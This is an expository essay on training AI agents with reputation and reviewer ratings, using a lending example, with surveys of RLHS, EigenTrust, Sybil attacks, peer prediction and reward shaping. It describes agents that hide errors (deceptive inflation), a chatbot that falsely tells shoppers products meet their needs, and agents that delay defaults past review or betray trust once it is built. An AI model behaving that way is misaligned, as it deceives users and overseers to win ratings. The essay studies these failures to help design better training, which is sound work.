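With even odds, the evaluator values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. A hidden failure therefore looks like −2, while a visible one would look like −4, so the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. With long odds, the evaluator is so suspicious that stopping after the driver looks terrible, even though it is the right decision. The agent then learns overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

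Telling reviewers to be more suspicious therefore does not reliably solve the problem. In this example, the agent stops hiding errors only once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 83%. Above that level, it wastes effort on proving its honesty if the installation is not worth the risk. A lending agent could make the same two mistakes. If it could reschedule payments, it might postpone defaults until after the review. If reviewers distrusted quick decisions, it might ask every applicant for documents that don't affect the outcome.

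Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a model of the evaluator's beliefs, so that it could allow for the missing information. They compared this with ordinary training in four settings, including the two in the table. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the adjusted version found it in three settings, although they attribute one of those results to luck. With even odds, the adjusted version still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. The feedback therefore can't rule out that she likes successes with the error messages off.

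These are tiny examples with a simulated evaluator, and real reviewers' beliefs probably can't be specified so exactly. But lending has the same gap, because a refusal looks identical whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted. Reviews can therefore show at most what reviewers think of refusals on average.

A bank could reveal some of these mistakes by approving a small random share of the applicants the agent wants to refuse. If 85% of them repay, reviewers learn that most of the agent's refusals of similar applicants are mistakes, though they still can't tell which ones. The bank would lose money on some extra defaults. A model by Lang and colleagues suggests that this approach could help. In their model, an evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves, and reasons perfectly about the rest, rates it correctly on average even if she sees nothing.

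### Ratings that come before the results

A loan officer can rate a lending decision the same afternoon, but the borrower may not default until two years later. Her rating therefore depends on how she expects the loan to turn out, and the agent may have influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would take too long and could harm people, so a second model simulates the outcomes.

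Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The shopper has one firm requirement, such as a television that plays 3D films, and a choice of three products. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, which the shopper can't see. Some entries are blank, so the list doesn't always show whether a product meets the requirement. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store whose service it found more satisfying. One version of the chatbot was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons, made straight after the conversation. For another version, the simulated shopper learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement before it compared the stores, which they call *partial hindsight*.

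The real benefit to the shopper is scored from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,000 when $800 was enough gets 0.8. With the small model Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, also scored from −1 to 1, to 0.97, but the average benefit was −0.71. Training with hindsight produced satisfaction of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18.

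In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 3D, but the list did not specify whether the cheapest set, at $953, had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three sets had 3D, and the shopper bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the cheapest set's 3D capability was unknown and recommended a suitable set at $1,475.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person shopped with one of the two versions and rated it. They then learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the item afterwards.

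| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated both chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, although one chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Participants did not spend their own money or choose their own requirements, so real shoppers might be warier. Still, a company that had collected only these early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

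### How far simulated hindsight could reach

Hindsight does not need a perfect simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's underlying model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm as long as the simulator does not take the chatbot's claims as input, because raising false hopes then does not increase the chatbot's reward. The chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if a loan simulator underestimates defaults among restaurants, an agent trained on it will learn to approve too many restaurant loans.

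The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error left in a comparison is at most a constant times γ^N, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps of hindsight. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, every extra month lowers this limit by only 1%, so halving it takes almost six years. With γ at 0.9, halving it takes about seven months. This limit is a worst case, and a loan that ends after two years needs only two years of simulation. But an agent trained to weigh distant consequences needs reviewers who can see them, and Liang and colleagues accept that long, many-stage processes may need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

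They also used a language model as the reviewer and compared its judgments with people's in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model's choice of store matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the model can replace human reviewers, because a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about one attempt in 18. A generated review is also a prediction of what someone would think of the agent, so it can stand in for esteem only as far as the prediction is right, which is easier to check when the product is a television than when it is a mortgage.

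Partial hindsight also leaves out the options that nobody chose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 machine as the only suitable one, although a $770 machine also had adjustable racks. The shopper bought the $950 machine and it met the requirement, so the outcome did not reveal that the chatbot had overlooked a cheaper option. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator sees all the information about the products.

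The designers of a shopping chatbot can supply that information because they wrote the product list, but nobody knows which refused loan applicants would have repaid. A simulator could estimate this, but it would have to learn from borrowers the bank approved, whom the agent or its predecessors considered safe. If the bank has always refused people with irregular incomes, there are no repayments from them to train the simulator on, and reviewers will judge those refusals using estimates based on other borrowers.

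## Weighting reviewers and combining their scores

Chen would weight the two lenders, L1 and L2, and the public agency, G, by how highly others regard them. This rule is circular if they judge one another. L1's weight depends on L2's opinion of L1, and how much that opinion counts depends on L2's weight, which depends partly on L1's opinion of L2.

### Solving the circle

Search engines face the same problem when they rank a web page by the links it gets from other important pages. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) adapted the search engines' solution to file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some upload fakes. The same steps work for weighting reviewers.

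Each participant takes the number of good dealings it has had with every other participant, subtracts the number of bad ones, and replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose L1 has had nine good dealings and one bad one with L2, and three good and one bad with G. Its totals are 8 and 2. L1 then divides each total by their sum, 10, which gives 0.8 for L2 and 0.2 for G. Because each participant's scores add up to 1, a participant can't gain influence by giving its friends very high scores.

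Suppose L2 treats L1 and G in the same way, and G trusts both lenders equally (all these figures are invented):

| Trust given by | to L1 | to L2 | to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each reviewer starts with a weight of one third. In each round, every reviewer passes its whole weight to the others in the proportions shown. After one round, G has 0.2 × 1/3 from each lender, for a total of 0.133. L1 has 0.8 × 1/3 from L2 and 0.5 × 1/3 from G, for a total of 0.433.

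| Round | L1 | L2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| Final | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 |

The weights settle at values that another round does not change. The lenders together hold 10/12 and pass a fifth of it to G, which equals the 2/12 that G already has. Mathematicians call such a set of weights an *eigenvector* of the table, which gives the algorithm its name. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 participants, the weights settled in fewer than ten rounds.

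With these weights, the pleasing policy scores 0.758 and the strict policy 0.692. The strict policy scored higher when all three reviewers counted equally, so letting them weight one another reversed the result. The two lenders both like quick approvals and get most of their weight from each other.

The algorithm relies on what Kamvar and colleagues call *transitive trust*, the assumption that participants who supply honest files will probably also be honest about other people's files. That is plausible for file-sharing but less so for lenders, because L2 can be an excellent business partner to L1 and still know nothing about next year's defaults. The division step also discards information, because it gives zero both to a reviewer nobody has dealt with and to one who has treated everybody badly.

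### Choosing whom to trust first

If the two lenders trusted only each other, weight would flow from G to them and none would return, so G's weight would fall to zero and nothing G did could raise it. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by giving a fixed share of all the weight, *a*, to a list of *pre-trusted* participants in every round. Each participant's new weight is (1 − *a*) times what the ordinary round would give it, plus *a* times its share of the pre-trusted list.

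In the table below, half the weight goes back in each round, either to G alone or to L1 alone.

| Pre-trusted party | Weights (L1, L2, G) | Strict policy | Pleasing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 0.692 | 0.758 |
| G | 0.23, 0.23, 0.55 | 0.786 | 0.550 |
| L1 | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.655 | 0.818 |

The choice of pre-trusted party decides which policy the agent learns. The agent learns the strict policy once G holds more than a quarter of the weight, and sending about 12% of the weight back to G in each round is enough to give it that share.

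Kamvar and colleagues warn that a single colluder on the list would damage the results, and suggest keeping it very short, for example by including only the network's designers. They otherwise leave the choice of members to later research. The choice is fairly easy in their setting because honest people mostly agree on whether a music file plays, so almost any honest participant would do. But L1 and G can both be honest and still lead to opposite results. Chen's rule was supposed to let esteem determine which reviewers count, but here the designers decide much of that before anyone has expressed any esteem.

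### Collusion and fake reviewers

Pre-trusted participants protect against collusion. In one simulation by Kamvar and colleagues, 40% of the participants were malicious, uploading only fakes and giving all their trust to one another. About 87% of downloads were fake when users picked their sources at random, compared with about 10% when they favoured sources with high EigenTrust scores. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of the 10%. Without pre-trusted participants, the colluders' scores rose sharply.

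More patient attackers did better. When the colluders supplied genuine files half the time, the share of fake downloads rose to 28%. In another simulation, some colluders uploaded only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for partners who uploaded only fakes. This produced about 5,000 fake downloads for 500 genuine uploads, roughly twice as many as when every colluder mixed genuine and fake files. A lender could similarly deal fairly with other lenders for years, then use the weight its reviews had gained to praise a bad scoring program.

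One reviewer can also pose as several, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. With a plain average, one fake account that copies L1's ratings is enough for the pleasing policy to win, by 0.725 to 0.700. EigenTrust without pre-trusted parties does even worse. L1 can't give trust to itself, but it can give all its trust to the fake, which gives all of its own to L1, and the two eventually collect the entire weight. If half the weight returns to G in each round, L1 and its fake hold 36%, compared with 23% for L1 alone, and the strict policy still wins, by 0.767 to 0.579.

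Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that this weakness extends beyond EigenTrust to every useful *symmetric* rule. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of who trusts whom and gives no participant a special position. Suppose an attacker near the bottom of the ranking builds a complete copy of the network out of fake accounts. The fake copy of the top participant has the same connections as the real one, so a symmetric rule must rank them equally, and the attacker now controls an account tied for first place. Loiseau's lecture slides on reputation systems, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule stops all attackers from gaining rank even if they may add only one fake account each.

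The rules that do resist fakes measure trust outwards from a chosen starting participant. Loiseau describes two:

- *Max-flow* treats trust as water running through pipes from the starting participant, where more trust means a wider pipe. An attacker's fakes lie behind the attacker, so none of them can receive more than the attacker's own pipes carry. But if some of a rival's water runs through the attacker, the attacker can cut it off and overtake the rival.
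- *PathRank* uses only the shortest chain of trust from the starting participant. Fakes cannot shorten the attacker's own chain. They cannot push a higher-ranked rival down either, because a rival whose shortest chain ran through the attacker would already rank below it.

Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* also treats full personalisation, where each user gets a separate set of scores, as necessary for resisting fake identities completely. People choosing a seller can each use their own scores, but an agent in training needs one reward, so its designers again have to choose whom to trust first, this time for everybody.

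Many working systems have no such protection. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observed that they rely on keeping the algorithm secret, avoiding high-stakes uses, or having outside information about who the bad users are. He proposed a system with a mathematical guarantee instead. A bank has plenty of outside information because it knows which lenders and agencies exist, but the makers of a public chatbot often don't know who is behind an account. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers read distorted text from an image, which is a much weaker obstacle now that software can read it. Hilel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that training on votes from even a single user could change a language model's behaviour for everyone.

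L1 can gain weight without a fake. If it stops trusting G and gives all its trust to L2, its weight rises from 41.7% to 42.9%, while G's drops from 16.7% to 9.5%. Loiseau also shows that if a rule is symmetric and extra trust never lowers anyone's rank, somebody can always improve their own rank by misreporting whom they trust.

### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

Being respected by other reviewers is at best indirect evidence that a reviewer's ratings are right. A bank could instead check some of each reviewer's ratings against what happened and give more weight to the reviewers whose ratings were closer. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) presents a method of this kind for cases where most reviewers are wrong in the same direction.

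Each rating can be modeled as the true reward plus the reviewer's systematic bias and random noise. Averaging more ratings removes the noise but leaves the bias. If a biased majority makes a worse action look best, an agent that learns successfully from the combined ratings will settle on that action, and its total loss will grow in proportion to the time it runs.

The method starts by giving all reviewers equal weight, then audits a random sample of steps, typically one in ten. In each audit, a trusted check assigns a value to the agent's action, and the algorithm calculates each reviewer's error as the distance between their rating and that value. It multiplies the reviewer's weight by e^(−η × error), where a larger η lowers the weight more for the same error, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

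The same calculation can start from the EigenTrust weights of 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12. If the bank follows up the pleasing policy's loans and repeatedly finds that it is worth 0.3, as G said, then L1's error is 0.6, L2's is 0.5 and G's is zero. With η at 0.5, G's weight rises from 17% to 21% after one audit and 26% after two. The strict policy then leads the pleasing policy by 0.716 to 0.707. After ten audits, G's weight is 75%.

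Ghasemi and Crowley prove that biased reviewers lose influence exponentially fast if honest reviewers match the audits better by a fixed margin. With eight biased reviewers, two honest ones, a margin of 0.5 and η at 0.5, the biased group's share of influence falls below 3% within 20 audits.

The researchers tested the method with simulated reviewers, 80% of them biased in the main experiments. In one, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 20 points, lava that took away 50, and a "candy" square worth almost nothing. The biased reviewers gave the candy 10 points and took off only 1 for lava. Agents that learned from the mean or median rating went to the candy, while the audited agent reached the goal. In another experiment, the agent chose among ten options. The researchers also compared their method with Dawid–Skene, an older technique that estimates each reviewer's reliability from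 how well they agree with the others. Dawid–Skene worked best when 20% of the reviewers were biased and failed once a majority were. No method worked when all the reviewers were biased.

The biased reviewers in the grid experiment are easy to catch because those who overrate candy also lie about lava, which is the only thing the audit checks. If they had lied only about candy, the audit would have given the agent no reason to distrust them. An audit of defaults would likewise miss a reviewer who misjudges refused applicants.

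A third experiment trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while most reviewers rewarded it for standing still. The method succeeded, but according to the listed settings, the audit signal was the true reward itself. A designer who has the true reward for a tenth of all steps could presumably train on it directly. Ghasemi and Crowley see the need for people to write the checks by hand as the main limitation of their work.

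Reviewers' accuracy can also be compared only if they are all rating the same thing. If L1 is rating speed, its score of 0.9 for the pleasing policy may be exactly right, but checking that score against an audit of defaults will penalize L1 for rating something else.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check

When there is no outcome to audit, a bank might pay reviewers for agreeing with one another, but this encourages them to report whatever they think others will report.

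Loiseau's slides contain an example, adapted here to lending. A scoring program is equally likely to be good or poor. Loan officers have a satisfactory experience 85% of the time with a good program and 45% of the time with a poor one. An officer who had a bad experience should think the program is probably poor, but she should still expect a 54% chance that another officer was satisfied. If the bank pays officers for agreeing with each other, she'll earn more on average by reporting that she was satisfied.

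*Peer prediction* removes this incentive by turning her report into a forecast of the other officer's report. If she reports satisfaction, the bank calculates a 71% chance that the other officer will also report satisfaction. If she reports a bad experience, it lowers that chance to 54%. It then pays her 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. After a bad experience, she expects 0.751 for telling the truth and 0.720 for lying. Telling the truth also earns her more after a good experience, provided the other officer is honest.

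That proviso is a weakness, because if every officer always reports satisfaction, each earns 0.917 for doing so and only 0.784 for reporting a bad experience, so no officer has a reason to stop. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, though officers who talk to one another could easily arrange it. The bank also needs to know the probabilities in advance. Even when the method produces honest reviews, they may be uninformed, since two officers who never see the defaults can truthfully report that they are satisfied.

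### Mean, median and minimum

Even with agreed weights, designers have to choose how to turn conflicting ratings into one number. Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied both reputation and voting for decades, but Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, list reputation as absent and voting as unused in current agents built on language models. With equal weights, three simple rules give these results:

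| Rule | Strict policy | Pleasing policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.67 | strict |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.8 | pleasing |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 | strict |

The median depends only on the middle rating, so G could lower its rating of the pleasing policy from 0.3 to zero without changing the median. This is useful if G is unreasonable, but harmful if G is the only reviewer who sees the defaults. The minimum gives every reviewer a near-veto. It favours the strict policy because the lenders dislike that policy only mildly, but it would also let one unreasonable reviewer block any policy.

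The choice of reviewers can matter more than the rule for combining their scores. If a refused applicant joins the panel and gives the strict policy 0.1 and the pleasing policy 0.9, the pleasing policy wins under all three rules.

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a model learns from such comparisons when reviewers want different things and the data don't record who wanted what. The usual training method ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative.

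Suppose every reviewer always chooses the policy she rates higher. With only two policies, the pleasing one wins two of three comparisons, and the strength of G's objection has no effect. (If people choose less consistently when they barely care, G's strong preference counts for more and the strict policy can win.) Suppose the designer then adds two slower versions of the strict policy, which the lenders put last and G puts above the pleasing policy. If every reviewer compares every pair, the strict policy wins seven of its nine comparisons and the pleasing policy wins six, so the strict policy now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two. A designer who decides which answers people compare therefore influences the result, perhaps without knowing it.

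Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range indicates that people disagree, and designers can then favour answers whose scores are good even near the bottom of their range. In their experiments with chatbots, this made the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

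In Community Notes, on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm selects notes to show based on whether people who usually disagree with each other both find them helpful, an approach known as *bridging*.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. The algorithm predicts each rating as the sum of four parts:

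predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to raters in general. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ represents how well the note matches the rater's taste. The algorithm uses past ratings, and no information about anyone's politics, to place every rater and note on a scale. The product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side. The algorithm adjusts all these numbers to make its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. X shows a note only if *i*ₙ is high enough. The taste term accounts for most of the support that comes from only one side, so that support raises *i*ₙ only slightly.

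Suppose 80 raters are on one side, with *f*ᵤ = 1, and 20 are on the other, with *f*ᵤ = −1. All 80 find note A helpful and none of the 20 do, while 60% of each group find note B helpful. Note A has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6. If μ, *i*ᵤ and the penalty are set to zero for simplicity, then for note A, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must equal 1 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ must equal 0, so *i*ₙ is 0.5. For note B, *i*ₙ is 0.6, so B scores higher, and the larger group gets no advantage from its size.

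Treating the lenders as one side and G as the other gives the strict policy 0.775 and the pleasing policy 0.575. This is only an illustration, because three reviewers are far too few for an algorithm to discover sides. Bridging also assumes that lenders share a bias, so a third lender who agreed with the first two would not change the scores. That would be wrong if each lender had independent evidence.

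Bridging makes it harder for one faction to control the score, but a faction that knows the method can adapt. Its members could rate like their opponents until the algorithm places them on the other side, and then support one of their own faction's notes. Groups can also agree and still be wrong. If the lenders and the agency both prefer fewer loans to people with irregular incomes, a bridging score will favour refusing these applicants even if most would repay.

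Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training language models on these ratings, an approach they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. Models would write notes alongside people, human raters with different viewpoints would judge all the notes in the same way, and the ratings would be used to improve the models. This is probably the closest existing proposal to Chen's. Its reviewers are third parties who judge the system's work, and it has a definite rule for combining their opinions, though that rule rewards agreement between raters with opposing views and does not depend on how highly others regard them.

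The paper sets out a design and a research agenda. In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI systems could submit notes for human rating. The pilot provides the reviews such training would need, but does not itself train any model on them. Li and colleagues recognise that a model might learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that win over both sides without being accurate. Raters may also struggle to keep up if models produce many more notes than people do.

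### Reviewers who exaggerate

All these rules work on the ratings that reviewers choose to give, so reviewers can change the result by exaggerating. With the plain average, the pleasing policy, which L1 prefers, loses to the strict policy by 0.667 to 0.733. If L1 lowers its rating of the strict policy from 0.6 to 0.3, the strict policy's average falls to 0.633 and the pleasing policy wins. G can respond by giving the pleasing policy zero. Once all three reviewers use only 0 and 1, the average becomes a majority vote, which the pleasing policy wins by 0.67 to 0.33, and reviewers can no longer express how strong their preferences are.

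The minimum is also easy to manipulate, since L1 only has to rate the strict policy below 0.3. With the median, G loses and can't change that by exaggerating. Among the reviewers, G's rating of the strict policy is already the highest and its rating of the pleasing policy the lowest, so making either more extreme doesn't change the median. Exaggeration fails here because the median doesn't depend on how strong G's objection is, even when the objection is sincere.

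Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar trade-off in training from comparisons. They showed that existing methods, including some designed to respect diverse preferences, give people a reason to misreport what they prefer. A single strategic person can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. But if a method never rewards misreporting, its worst-case result is *k* times worse for the group than the best available policy, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. With three reviewers, the group might get only a third of the possible benefit.

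One method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median of the estimates, and scores options conservatively when it has little data on them. This removes most of the incentive to misreport, and the learned policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided the data cover the relevant options well enough. A public chatbot with thousands of raters might come close to these conditions, but a credit-scoring system with a few lenders and one agency would not.

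Peer prediction might not make these lenders honest either, because it assumes that reviewers care only about what the bank pays them for their reports. A lender that profits from fast approvals also cares which policy the agent learns, so the payment for an honest rating would have to exceed those profits.

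## Turning a reputation score into a reward

Once the bank has set the reviewers' weights, it can combine their verdicts on each decision into one rating. The agent's designers then have to decide how to turn a series of ratings into a reputation score, and what reward to give the agent for that score.

### A standing score

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a score with a basis in statistics:

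score = (good reviews + 1) / (good reviews + bad reviews + 2)

The added numbers have the same effect as giving every new agent one imaginary good review and one imaginary bad one. A new agent therefore scores 0.5, and a good first review raises it to 0.67. The score estimates the probability that the next review will be good, assuming every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any reviews came in. The *beta distribution*, which gives the method its name, describes how uncertain that estimate is.

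A mixed review counts toward both totals, so a rating of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the good total and 0.3 to the bad one. If the bank wants a large loan to count five times as much as a small one, the same rating on a large loan adds 3.5 and 1.5, so an agent can't earn a high score on tiny loans alone. Jøsang and Ismail also give a review more weight if the reviewer has a good record, much as Chen suggested. Under their formula, one good review counts as 0.5 if the reviewer has three good reports and no bad ones, 0.29 if the reviewer has three of each, and 0 if the reviewer has no record.

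The same bad review does much less damage to an agent with a long record:

| Record | Score before | Score after one bad review | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good reviews | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| 98 good reviews | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |

This is reasonable for an estimate, because one failure in 99 cases is weak evidence that an agent is unreliable. But it is a poor incentive, because a lapse lowers an agent's score less the longer the agent has behaved well.

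Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to give old reviews less weight. Each time a new review arrives, the system multiplies the existing totals by a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the total for good reviews can never exceed 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The highest possible score is then 11/12, or 0.917, and one bad review lowers it to 0.833, whether the agent has had 100 good reviews or 10,000. With a factor of 0.99, the total can approach 100, and one bad review then lowers the score by only about 0.01.

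Fading also lets the score recover faster after a failure. With a factor of 0.9, ten further good reviews bring it back up to 0.888. A bank that wants a serious failure to affect the score for years therefore can't rely on a low forgetting factor unless it gives serious failures extra weight.

### Paying for the level or the change

The designers could reward the agent at every step with either its current score or the change in its score. Suppose two agents each start with a score of 0.5 and take three steps. One is steady, while the other wins people's trust and then betrays it.

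| Agent | Scores after each step | Total if paid the level | Total if paid the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Betrayer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

If the reward at each step is the score itself, both agents receive the same total, because the betrayer's two good steps make up for its bad one. Using the change in score instead gives the betrayer rewards of +0.3, 0 and −0.6. These changes always add up to the final score minus the starting score, since every score in between is added once and subtracted once.

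Using the level of the score as the reward at each step also gives the agent a reason to take longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. An agent with a score of 0.6 receives 0.6 if it decides on an application immediately, but a total of 1.8 if it asks two pointless questions first and the applicant doesn't mind. Jøsang and Ismail also present their scores on a scale from −1 to 1, which gives an agent with a low score the opposite incentive. A score of 0.4 becomes −0.2, so every extra step reduces the agent's total reward, and it gains by refusing the applicant at once.

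Rewarding the change in score avoids both problems, but only if the agent loses reward when its score falls. Slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. An agent rewarded only for improving its reputation could similarly let its score fall from 0.6 to 0.5, earn a reward for raising it back to 0.6, and repeat.

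With the beta score, a single review changes the score by

(rating − current score) / (number of earlier reviews + 3)

The agent therefore earns reward for doing better than its record, and the amounts shrink as the record grows. Suppose that skipping a document check saves effort worth 0.05 but turns a good review into a bad one. If we count only the immediate reward, skipping the check after 8 reviews lowers it by 1/11, or 0.091, which is more than the effort saved. After 98 reviews, the reduction is only 1/101, or 0.010, so the agent does better by skipping the check.

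### The link to reward shaping

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help an agent learn a difficult task, as the cyclist's designers did. This is called *reward shaping*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Its method gives each state a number, called its *potential*. At every step, the added reward is γ times the potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one, where γ is the discount factor.

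The reputation score can serve as the potential if it is part of the state. If S is the score before a step and S′ the score after it, the added reward is γS′ − S. Over a series of steps, the discounted total is

(γS₁ − S₀) + γ(γS₂ − S₁) + γ²(γS₃ − S₂) + …

The γS₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γS₁ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so only γᵀS_T − S₀ remains after T steps. Because the score never exceeds 1 and γ is below 1, γᵀS_T shrinks towards zero as T grows. Every policy therefore ends up with the same addition, −S₀, whether or not the agent betrays people's trust, and the best policy stays the best.

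The plain change in score looks almost identical, but it differs by a small remainder:

S′ − S = (γS′ − S) + (1 − γ)S′

The bracketed term doesn't affect which policy is best, so any lasting effect comes from (1 − γ)S′, a small share of the new level (1% when γ is 0.99). In a task that never ends, rewarding the change is therefore equivalent to rewarding 1% of the level. If esteem is the only reward, both methods rank policies in the same order.

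Rewarding the change in score therefore does not reliably deter an agent from building up a good reputation and betraying trustors much later. Suppose each step is a month, and the betrayer's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, stays there for two years, and then falls to 0.2 for good. The steady agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and stays there, for a total reward of 0.1. With γ at 0.99, the betrayer gains 0.3 and then loses 0.6 × 0.79, for a total of −0.17. With γ at 0.9, the loss shrinks to 0.6 × 0.08, and the betrayer's total of 0.25 is higher than the steady agent's. At each value of γ, rewarding the level of the score would rank the two agents the same way as rewarding the change. The steady agent did better in the three-step example because the task ended right after the betrayal and the later steps counted in full.

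Chen wants esteem to make some policies better than they would otherwise be. In the trust game described earlier, it was supposed to make returning half the money better than keeping it all. Ng and colleagues' result implies that the safe form of the reward, γS′ − S, could not do that, though it might help an agent learn faster. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), simple learning programs that keep a table of estimated values respond to this reward much as if they had started with the potential, S, as their first estimate. Reviews could speed up learning in this way for a bank that already trusts its task reward and has reviewers who can recognise early that a case is going well.

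If Chen wants reviews to affect which policy is best, he can't use the kind of added reward that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind can make a worse policy look best in some environments, unless designers know more about the environment.

### Endings and changing standards

If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀS_T does not cancel, and it is larger for an agent that finishes with a high score. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

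In the three-step example, with no discounting, this would give the steady agent rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.6, and the betrayer 0.3, 0 and −0.8. Both total −0.5, so the whole penalty for betrayal came from the ending term that the safe version removes. A bank that wants to punish betrayal should keep that term, even though it changes the best policy.

A bank that rewards an agent for changes in its reputation score has to choose carefully when each episode ends. Designers commonly cut an agent's experience into short episodes to give it more variety (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, 2023). If episodes end after 12 months and bad loans default after 24, the agent will learn to have a good score at month 12, before the bad loans default. The method in that paper also keeps a potential above zero at the end of an episode, in exchange for faster learning.

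A reputation score also depends on past reviews, while the standard theory gives each state a fixed potential. Designers can include the review totals in the state so that agents with different totals are in different states. Alternatively, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states an agent has visited.

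Reviewers' standards and weights may change during training too. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 proof that covers this, provided that each score uses the standards in force when the agent reached that point. This is easy to get wrong, because many programs store old steps and train on them again. Suppose a stored step took the score from 0.80 to 0.81, which gives a shaping reward of about 0.002 with γ at 0.99. The bank later gives G more weight, and the second score falls to 0.70. The program has to recalculate both scores, because if it updates only the second, the reward for the same step becomes −0.107.

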